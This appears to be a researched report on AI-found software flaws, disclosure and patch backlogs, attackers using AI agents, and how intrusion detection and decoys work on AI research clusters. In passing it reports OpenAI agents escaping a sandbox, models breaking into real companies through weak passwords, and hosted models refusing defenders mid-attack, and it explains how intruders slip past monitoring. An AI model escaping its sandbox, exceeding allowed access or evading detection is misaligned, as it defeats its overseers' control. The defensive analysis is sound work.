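The evidence supports keeping a few flaws secret for a short time much better than keeping many secret for years. Based on the table above, a government that held 20 flaws for five years should expect between five and ten of them to become public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that a few spare flaws may be enough and that attackers should plan to use a particular zero-day mostly in the short term. The harm from keeping a flaw secret also depends on how many people run the software, so it is much harder to justify for a flaw in an encryption library that millions of websites use than for one in a rare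 device.

An AI developer has a similar choice when its testers find a flaw in somebody else's software. It could keep the flaw secret for future tests of its models, but its own servers would stay exposed along with everyone else's. If it publishes the details before a patch exists, attackers can use them immediately. It can avoid both problems by telling the maker privately and publishing after the patch, provided the maker fixes the flaw.

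### Four days after a patch

Attackers can work out where a flaw was by comparing the patched program with the previous version to see what changed. Users may then have very little time to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

On 28 August 2026 JFrog released a patch for Artifactory, the package mirror that many developers use. The flaw, CVE-2026-82329, let anyone who could reach a server with the default settings become its administrator without logging in. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), the official catalogue entry, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. It differs from the flaw that The Stack (2026), a technology news site, says OpenAI's agents used to leave their sandbox.

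The Stack reports that decoy servers run by the security company watchTowr began recording attacks on 1 September, four days after the patch. The next day CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Nobody has reported an attack from before 28 August, although an attacker who avoided the decoys could have used the flaw earlier as a zero-day.

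JFrog had already fixed the servers it runs for customers in the cloud. Customers who ran their own servers had to upgrade them, and some may have already done so earlier that month. The company published 43 Artifactory flaws on four dates between 27 July and 28 August, and a customer who had installed the 25 August fixes was still vulnerable to this one.

SecurityWeek (2026) reports that, in Verizon's latest annual data breach study, the median time for full patching in 2025 was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. A company that took 43 days over the Artifactory patch would finish on 10 October, 39 days after the first recorded attacks. Even a company that took only a week would have finished three days after those attacks.

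The upgrade also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The attackers on watchTowr's decoys created administrator tokens for themselves, so a customer who upgraded late should cancel old tokens and search the server's records for signs of a break-in. Keeping Artifactory off the internet protects it from most outsiders, but not from an intruder elsewhere in the company's network or an agent in a sandbox.

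Four days is fast but no longer unusual. Google's estimate of the average time from patch to first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a yearly review by Google's incident response company Mandiant, puts the average at about −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began about a week before the patch.

The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be (9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days, and prompt patching would still have helped with nine of the ten. A median is less sensitive to such extremes. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that flaws entered CISA's catalogue a median of 5.0 days after publication in 2025, compared with 8.5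 days a year earlier. That median covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Among newly published flaws with high severity scores, Rapid7 could confirm exploitation of only 0.8 per cent.

### Why most intruders don't need a zero-day

Exploits, including N-days, started 32 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Phone calls that tricked employees accounted for 11 per cent, access left over from an earlier break-in for 10 per cent and deceptive emails for 6 per cent. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. Verizon's figures are similar, with 31 per cent for exploited flaws and 13 per cent for stolen or misused credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

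Many of the exploited flaws already had patches. In 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent the year before. An attacker who can use an unfixed flaw has little reason to spend $50,000 on a zero-day, or to risk exposing one they already own. AI agents can also break in without a zero-day, as Anthropic's models did when they got into real companies through weak passwords.

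Ablon and Bogart observe that attackers turn to zero-days for targets that keep up with their patches. A well-run AI developer does keep up, and its weights are worth far more than an exploit costs. Canal's upper price of $100,000 is about 0.13 per cent of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

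## How AI models change the finding and fixing of unknown flaws

Zero-day exploits are expensive largely because they are scarce, and AI models are making the flaws behind them much easier to find. In early 2026 Anthropic spent less than $20,000 searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine running it. Somebody still has to check each finding, write a patch and install it, and attackers can use their own models in the meantime.

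### How a model searches for a flaw

Suppose a program reads image files, each of which includes the image's width. A model reading the code finds that the program sets aside memory for 4,000 pixels per row but doesn't seem to check that the image is narrower than that. The check may be elsewhere in the code, so the model makes an image file with a false, larger width and opens it in the program. If the program writes past the end of the memory it set aside, the flaw is real. The model can then write a patch that rejects oversized images, open the same file again to test the patch, and run the program's usual tests to make sure that ordinary images still open.

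*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran such searches on a large scale. Each copy of the model worked in a container with the program and its source code but no internet access. The researchers gave each copy a different file to focus on, so that hundreds of copies wouldn't all find the same flaw. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, such as those that handle data from the internet. Finally, another copy read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

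Confirming that a flaw is real matters more than suspecting one, because most code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model that flags 90 per cent of the flawed functions and 1 per cent of the others will flag nine flawed functions and about 100 sound ones. Only about 8 per cent of its reports would be right, and a programmer checking them all would soon stop reading them. Testing each report on the running program removes nearly all of the false ones.

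Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program as soon as it accesses memory that it shouldn't, which confirms the error independently of the model's report. Anthropic used this method with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 bugs it sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were real.

Other flaws cause no crash. A program that lets somebody log in without a password may otherwise run normally, so the model has to confirm the flaw by logging in without one. It also has to work out what the program was supposed to forbid, which the code may not make clear. Even a confirmed crash doesn't show that an outsider could cause it or that it would do much harm.

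### The AI Cyber Challenge and Big Sleep

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted these flaws in real open-source programs. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

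The contest's organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could count the ones that every system missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a patch that passes a contest's tests might still cause trouble for a program's users.

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches real programs for flaws, found one in SQLite, a database built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another Google tool, CodeMender, which uses the company's Gemini model to fix flaws automatically.

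### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for unknown flaws. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source projects.

One early find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major online video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. A special number marks the parts that don't belong to any slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so nobody noticed that in a frame with a very large number of slices, one slice would be given that special number. FFmpeg would then treat an area that belongs to no slice as part of that one and write outside its memory.

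Researchers had tested FFmpeg for years by fuzzing, or feeding a program millions of random files and watching for crashes. A random video is very unlikely to have enough slices to cause this error, but a model that reads the code can detect that the two numbers conflict. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn the flaw into a working attack.

Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that its ability to build attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting access. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched these flaws, so they posed no danger to users who had updated.

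In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model can reach this level by developing zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement. It seems to conflict with Irregular's tests, in which Astra failed against fully hardened targets, although OpenAI can draw on evidence that Irregular didn't have.

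### How well the findings hold up

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The partners counted the flaws themselves, and Mozilla's comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

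By the same date, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security companies, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real, but 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

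Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, tended to rate flaws as less severe than the model did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both the model and a maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers usually know better than an outsider whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also play down flaws in their own work.

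Maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had a worse experience with Anthropic's newer service, OSS Scanner. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined 34 published reports that curl had received through the service. The maintainers had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. These reports don't contradict the 90.6 per cent figure, because OSS Scanner leaves the checking to the maintainers, but they show how important that checking is.

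In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic has released too few details for anyone to check its claims, and he denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic withholds the details because most of the flaws have no patch. For some flaws, it has published a cryptographic hash of its report. Readers can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that another model would have missed it.

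### Attackers with models

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attackers still needed a valid password. It worked because the tool's developer had written an exception that conflicted with the login rules. Fuzzing tends to miss such mistakes because they don't crash the program.

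The exploit contained tutorial-like comments, neat help menus and an invented severity score, all typical of code from language models. Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence that a model helped write the exploit is much stronger, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a patch. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably hindered them.

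Attackers soon gave models more of the work. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a 2026 case in which attackers broke into a cloud system with AI agents and used them to plan, build and run a mass credential theft, all in under six hours.

In November Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compared popular web programs before and after a patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. Google said it had never before seen attackers automate the whole process without a person involved.

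The flaws it attacked were N-days. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's explanation for why models help attackers more with N-days than with zero-days. A search for a zero-day may cover an entire program, while a search for an N-day can start from the few lines the patch changed.

The server also held stolen data. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many organisations the operator had attacked, or establish that an exploit written by the system had led to the thefts. The operator also had ordinary password-guessing tools, which may have done much of the damage.

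Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of about eight a month in 2025. One month's increase doesn't show that AI was responsible, and skilled groups still exploit zero-days without any known help from it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese spies had used a zero-day in VMware's vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines, for more than two months before a patch came out in November.

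Models also produce many exploits that don't work. In October, PHP, a language used by many websites, received patches for two flaws. Hundreds of useless exploits then appeared online, and defenders had to check them all. The agents that attackers use are fairly noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

### The makers' queue

A developer can search for flaws faster by running more copies of a model. Adding people to check and repair those flaws is much harder, so reports pile up when they arrive faster than people can handle them.

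Suppose a model sends 100 reports a week about a group of open-source projects. Seventy describe real flaws, five of them dangerous. Volunteers can check 60 reports a week, in the order they arrive, and can fix 20 flaws a week. After 26 weeks, the model will have reported 1,820 real flaws and the volunteers will have fixed 520, leaving 1,300 unfixed. A flaw added to the end of that queue would wait 65 weeks for a patch.

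Faster checking is valuable even though it doesn't reduce the number of unfixed flaws. If the volunteers got enough help to check all 100 reports, they would still have 1,300 unfixed flaws after 26 weeks, because they could still fix only 20 a week. But they would know which flaws were dangerous and could fix all five dangerous ones each week before the rest. With the slower checking, they would reach only about three of the five, leaving 52 dangerous flaws in unread reports after six months.

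Anthropic's figures show a large backlog. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and VulnCheck took the later ones from Anthropic's public ledger.

| | 22 May 2026 | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in open-source projects | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers (May) or listed in the ledger (later) | 1,596 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
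| Fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | Not given | 2 | 1,670 |

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls 217 fixes from 37,966 findings "a staggering failure", but this is too harsh on the maintainers because nobody had told them about most of the findings. The fixes are 3 per cent of the findings listed in the ledger, which is still very low. The ledger also undercounts fixes. In September it showed 202 while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, so the 15 fixes added in the autumn don't reliably show how quickly maintainers fix flaws.

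Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slower cases that were still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Checking was a bottleneck too. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). With OSS Scanner, projects can choose to receive findings that nobody at Anthropic has verified, which moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the projects' maintainers.

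Long queues of unpatched flaws are more dangerous when several people are searching with similar models. The makers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen other researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the OpenSSH team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. The 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger may have a similar cause. If such cases are common, RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year is now much too low, and an attacker has a fair chance of finding a flaw during a 65-week wait for a patch.

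By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after they report it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on slow software makers, but a volunteer with a 65-week queue can't meet it. The finder then has to either publish an unpatched flaw or wait longer.

Models could shorten this queue by also writing the patches. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, uses AI agents to write patches and now offers these patches to some customers before its engineers have finished reviewing them. These customers get protection sooner but risk a patch breaking something.

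### The users' queue

Each finished patch then waits in a second queue at each organisation that uses the software until it is installed. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month in 2025. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in one release in October 2026 and attributed the number to searches by AI models. In November it fixed nearly 1,100 more.

Microsoft bundles many fixes into each Windows update, so administrators don't have to install 1,100 separate patches. But a larger update changes more code, so careful administrators have more to test before they install it. They can reduce the work by starting with the flaws that attackers are known to use. Of roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026 by mid-November, only around 200 had entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The catalogue is always somewhat out of date, though, and a system like exploit_agent could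 attack a newly patched flaw before anyone has listed it.

A flaw in Java, which runs much of the world's business software, shows that patches can be hard to install even when they are released quickly. News of the flaw leaked in November, and Java's makers released patches the same afternoon. However, Hackaday notes that ordinary tools for checking a program's dependencies won't find the flaw, because it is in the software that runs Java programs, not in a library. Companies have to replace that software everywhere, including inside every container image (the file from which a container starts). AI developers run much of their work in containers, so they may have many copies to find.

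### Who gains

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from these models than attackers in the end, as they did from fuzzing. Software makers have the source code and can search it before release, as SQLite's developers did with Big Sleep's help. Users never have to patch the flaws removed at that stage. Old code also contains a limited number of flaws. If the projects in the example contained 3,640, the model would find them all within a year and the volunteers would finish the repairs two and a half years later, provided nobody added new ones.

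During those years, attackers would have the easier job, because they need only one exploit that works and lose little if others fail, while defenders have to repair every dangerous flaw without breaking the program. Faster patching by software makers can even help attackers for a time if users are slow to install the patches. Anthropic warns that this interim period brings new risks.

VulnCheck thinks the danger has been exaggerated. By November it had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is weak evidence of what attackers could do with the same model, because most flaws are never exploited and a defender had found and reported these.

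The balance probably depends most on who controls the code. In May Anthropic said customers had used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in code they owned. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched 97 by then. A company that can repair its own programs and install the fixes overnight should benefit quite soon, but a hospital that has to wait for a supplier's patch, and then for a safe time to install it, is likely to be worse off before it benefits.

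AI developers fall somewhere in between. They have plenty of engineers and the best models, but they depend on young open-source programs that other people maintain. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts. If a developer also writes and tests the patch, it can protect its own servers without waiting for a volunteer and then offer the patch to everyone else.

### Restricted access for defenders

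Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview, so it gave access only to chosen partners. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for security companies, including SpecterOps.

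One objection to these schemes is that they leave other organisations with weaker tools. Those organisations benefit when a partner fixes a program they also use, but nobody searches the software they wrote themselves. They may include small companies and public bodies that can't afford specialists and would gain the most from a capable model. Hosted models may also refuse to help a defender during an attack, as they did with Hugging Face in July 2026, and the defender can't wait for an application to be approved.

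Anthropic has tried to reduce this gap by letting security professionals apply to use its public models without some of the usual safeguards, and by giving qualifying customers the search tools that its partners used. It also acknowledges that public models can already find many flaws. If Schneier is right that they find them as well as Mythos Preview does, restricting access to Mythos Preview does little harm to outsiders but also does little to hinder attackers. The Firefox experiment suggests that the restriction did more to limit attackers' ability to write exploits, at least at first.

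A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before it ends. If downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, the head start that Mythos Preview gave its users from April 2026 would have ended between August and November. By early November, most of the flaws it had found in open-source software had yet to appear in Anthropic's public ledger, let alone be patched. Restricting a model for longer would help only if maintainers used the time to fix more flaws, so paying people to check reports and write patches would probably protect more users than delaying the next model by a few months.

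## How intrusion detection works and why alarms are missed

A developer can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but it may still detect an intruder who exploits it, because most of what an intruder does on a network leaves a record somewhere. Getting the right record to a person who recognises it is hard because thousands of harmless records look much the same.

### From a record to a decision

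In the invented test, the testers used the evaluation service's credential to start a job in the release team's project. Suppose the blue team then writes a rule against this, and a real intruder later does the same thing at 2:10 a.m.

The program that runs the cluster writes a record of the new job, with the time, the credential and the project. A collector sends the record to a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management). The SIEM converts records from many sources to one format and applies its rules to each. The rule about evaluation credentials matches this record and raises an alarm.

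The SIEM then searches for related activity and finds that somebody used the same credential from a laptop 20 minutes earlier. It combines the two events into one case. The release project holds copies of finished models, so the SIEM rates the case as severe and pages the engineer on duty. She could cancel the credential, but that would stop every evaluation running that night as well as the intruder. She could wait to see what else the intruder controls, but the intruder may steal the weights in the meantime. She might also assume that a colleague is working late.

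Detection can fail at every step. The cluster may keep no record of new jobs, or the collector may deliver records only once a night, as it did when the testers first repeated their attack. The SIEM may rate the case as minor because nobody has recorded what the release project contains. The page may also reach an engineer who has already checked 40 harmless alarms that week. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on sorting alarms automatically, cites the break-in at the American retailer Target, where alarms went off but were overlooked among many others. It also cites IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

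### Signatures, profiles, behaviour rules and decoys

Most modern detection descends from Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning proposed that breaking into a system usually involves using it abnormally. Her model uses records of who did what to which file or program to build a profile of each user's normal activity, and raises an alarm when new activity differs too much from that profile. This method doesn't depend on identifying the flaw the intruder used, so in principle it can catch an intruder who uses a zero-day.

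The simplest profile is an average and a measure of spread. If an account opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the system might raise an alarm above 70 or below 10, three standard deviations from the average. According to Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), about 99.7 per cent of normal readings fall within that range if they follow a bell curve. A company that checks a million such readings a day would still get about 3,000 false alarms, and probably more, because real activity seldom follows a bell curve.

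Other profiles learn which action usually follows which. In Beznosov's example, a model that learns word pairs from "how is it going?" and "the sky is blue" will also accept "how is blue". An intruder can similarly avoid detection if each action is one that usually follows the action before it. An intruder can also change their activity gradually, until the system has learned to treat it as normal.

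A signature describes a known attack, such as a particular malicious file. Nobody can write a signature for an unknown flaw, but a signature may still catch a well-known tool that the intruder uses later.

A behaviour rule describes something a program should have no reason to do. For example, a program that converts datasets shouldn't open a command line. The strictest version lists everything a program may do and treats anything else as an attack. This works well for a program with one small job, but it doesn't work for a notebook in which researchers run whatever code they like.

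| Method | What raises an alarm | If the entry flaw is a zero-day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Activity that matches a known attack | Misses the entry but may catch a known tool later | Somebody must have seen the attack before |
| Profile | Activity far from what is normal for an account or machine | May catch the entry or a later step | Unusual work looks like an attack |
| Behaviour rule | An action a program should not take | May catch what the flaw lets the intruder do | Somebody must know how the program should behave |
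| Decoy | Any use of a false file, credential or system | Works whatever the flaw | Useless if the intruder never touches it |

### Why the steps after entry are easier to see

A zero-day exploit gives an intruder a new way into a system, but the intruder still has to look around, find credentials, use them and send data out, all of which defenders have watched people do for decades.

The security company Elastic analysed the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and recommends watching for four such steps:

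- a program that processes data starts a command line or a downloader;
- something collects credentials from files or from a program's settings;
- somebody uses those credentials from a new place or for a new purpose;
- a recently created program contacts an unusual address.

Elastic advises keeping these alarms on even for approved coding agents and the programs they start, since an intruder may be working through one. Elastic sells the detection rules it recommends. It replayed the intrusion with mock data, so its analysis doesn't show how many false alarms the rules would raise at a busy company.

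A defender has several chances to detect an intruder who must take several visible steps. If an intruder must take five steps after entry and the blue team has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each, its chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. That chance would be lower if one missing log hid several of the steps.

Some later steps are also well hidden. Hammouchi and Lenzini found that the credential-collecting program their decoys caught would have returned what it stole in the reply to the attacker's request, without connecting to a separate collection server. A defender who watched only for new outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

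### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a cluster produces a million events a day, ten of them hostile. A detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it will raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9 per cent of its alarms are real.

The same result follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of events that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

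p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9%.

People tend to overlook the base rate, p, and assume that a detector that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless events must be right about most of its alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to computer security. It began with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick ones.

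Axelsson imagined a small network with a few dozen users that produces a million records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. If the records are grouped in tens, there are 100,000 events, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate as low as one event in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58 per cent of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of one event in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and no more than 2 per cent of all alarms would be real.

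Whether people can trust an alarm therefore depends much more on the number of false alarms than on the number of missed events. In the cluster with a million events, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent would increase the share of alarms that are real from 0.9 to only 1 per cent. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would increase it to about 8 per cent.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites research on operators of power stations, factories and ships, which suggests that most people will have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. An event that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but the lack of an alarm adds little information because almost all events are harmless anyway.

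He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would not grow as quickly. AI agents may be an exception. Elastic reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder over five days, or roughly 3,500 a day. If that many of a cluster's million daily events were hostile, the same detector would raise about 3,150 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be real. But nobody can read 4,000 alarms a day, so the SIEM would have to group them into a few cases.

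### How a second signal helps

Before any alarm, the odds that an event in the example is hostile are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The odds become about 900 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.9 per cent.

If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds of an attack are multiplied by 900 again, to 8.1 to 1, which is a probability of about 89 per cent. Each day, the detectors would both flag about eight hostile events and one harmless one. But a blue team that requires both alarms misses more attacks, because both detectors flag only 81 per cent of hostile events (0.9 × 0.9).

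This calculation fails if the same harmless activity sets off both detectors. For example, a new training run could set off one detector that looks for new programs and another that looks for large transfers. If the second detector goes off for 20 per cent of the harmless events that set off the first, it multiplies the odds of a real attack by only 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The blue team then gets about eight true alarms and 200 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is about 4 per cent instead of 89 per cent.

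Two detectors can also miss the same attacks. A team that investigates whenever either one raises an alarm would catch 99 per cent of hostile events if the detectors missed events independently of each other. But if both read the same log, both will miss an intruder who avoids it.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several ways of combining signals on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company had 200 employees and 415,040 events a day, and Canale added 26 types of attack. In one method, every account, machine and job has a risk score r. Each signal of weight w raises it by the rule

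new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w = s / (1 + f/10).

Here s is the signal's strength and f is how many times a day the rule goes off. A signal of strength 1 from a rule that goes off ten times a day has a weight of 0.5, and two such signals raise the risk from zero to 0.75, enough for an alarm. If the rule goes off 90 times a day, each signal has a weight of 0.1, and it takes 12 of them to trigger an alarm. The risk also halves every six hours, so that old signals don't add up forever.

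Canale judged each method mainly by how many attacks it found before raising ten false alarms a day, because analysts have time to check only a limited number of alarms.

| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Profiles of normal activity | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
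| Signals combined for each account or machine | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Signals also shared between linked accounts and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Sharing signals between linked accounts and machines helped most when an attack crossed several systems. With false alarms limited to ten a day, it raised the proportion of these attacks detected from 62 to 81 per cent, compared with 63 to 66 per cent for attacks visible in only one system. But the SIEM needs data showing which records belong together. When Canale removed the list of which employee owns which device, false alarms rose by 64 per cent, because the SIEM treated a person and their laptop as two separate suspects.

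These results depend on complete logs from every system in the simulation and on the attacks being familiar. The method that shares signals found 97 per cent of the attack types it was tuned on, but 30 per cent of ten types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. His methods found almost none of the attackers' activity in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory within their limit on false alarms. Combining signals makes alarms more believable, but it can't compensate for events that no detector flags.

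### Why research clusters are hard to monitor

A bank has reason to look more closely at a program that nobody has seen before, but on a research cluster such a program is probably a new experiment. Researchers run new code all day, start jobs at night and move terabytes between machines, and a new project can change what is normal within a week.

Canale found that combined signals caught 70 per cent of attacks by new malicious programs, but only 5 per cent when 300 new harmless programs appeared each day. The share fell because the weighting formula cuts the signal from a rule that goes off 300 times a day to 1/31 of its strength.

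Inspecting the program files themselves helped. A model trained to recognise malicious files found 95 per cent of these attacks with only a few false alarms a day. But when the harmless programs came from software-building tools that the model hadn't been trained on, it raised between 57 and 539 false alarms a day. AI researchers often try new tools, so they could easily cause the same problem.

Large transfers are just as difficult to detect. In Canale's simulation, every method that kept false alarms low at first missed thefts of whole database tables and other bulk copies. He then built a separate profile for each account, table and hour of the day, which found 29 of the 39 thefts without any extra false alarms. A profile that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed most of the unusual bulk copies between sites. Canale designed the hourly profiles after seeing which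 attacks he had missed, so they may do less well against others. They would also do less well on a training cluster, where the timing of large copies depends on the progress of an experiment rather than the time of day.

Attacks are harder to detect in a larger company. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one of the better methods detected with at most ten false alarms a day fell from 62 to 32 per cent, because each attack had to be picked out from ten times as much harmless activity.

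A developer can detect intrusions more reliably by watching the parts of the cluster where activity stays regular. Researchers' code changes constantly, but perhaps only five services ever need to read the finished weights, so it is worth raising an alarm if any other service reads them. The developer can also have researchers register large transfers in advance, so that an unregistered one stands out. Limits on outgoing data work even when no detector can distinguish a theft from an experiment.

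### Decoys

Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem because almost nobody has an innocent reason to touch them. Suppose a decoy key catches only 10 per cent of hostile events but sets off a false alarm on just one harmless event in 100 million. An alarm then multiplies the odds that an event is hostile by 0.1 / 0.00000001, or ten million. In the cluster with ten hostile events a day, the probability that the alarm is real rises to about 99 per cent, so an engineer should respond immediately, even at night, although the key misses most attacks.

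A decoy on the open internet is different because strangers scan everything there. Hammouchi and Lenzini's InferD imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama and vLLM. It answers visitors with prewritten replies and never runs a model or anything a visitor sends. An operating system rule also blocks new outgoing connections, so an attacker can't use the decoy to attack others.

InferD ran on one server for eight weeks, from May to July 2026. The first visitors arrived within hours. Overall, 2,342 addresses sent 24,192 requests, and 71 per cent of the addresses sent only one. Nearly two-thirds of the requests were only for a list of models or the home page.

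Only 601 requests contained hidden code, and all of them came from three addresses and targeted the imitation of LiteLLM. The code was the credential-collecting program described earlier. A version that searched more cloud systems appeared three days after the first, so somebody was actively improving it. InferD flagged all 601 requests without a signature for the program, because it also looks for code in places where a normal request has none. A similar check on a real server might catch an attack that uses a zero-day.

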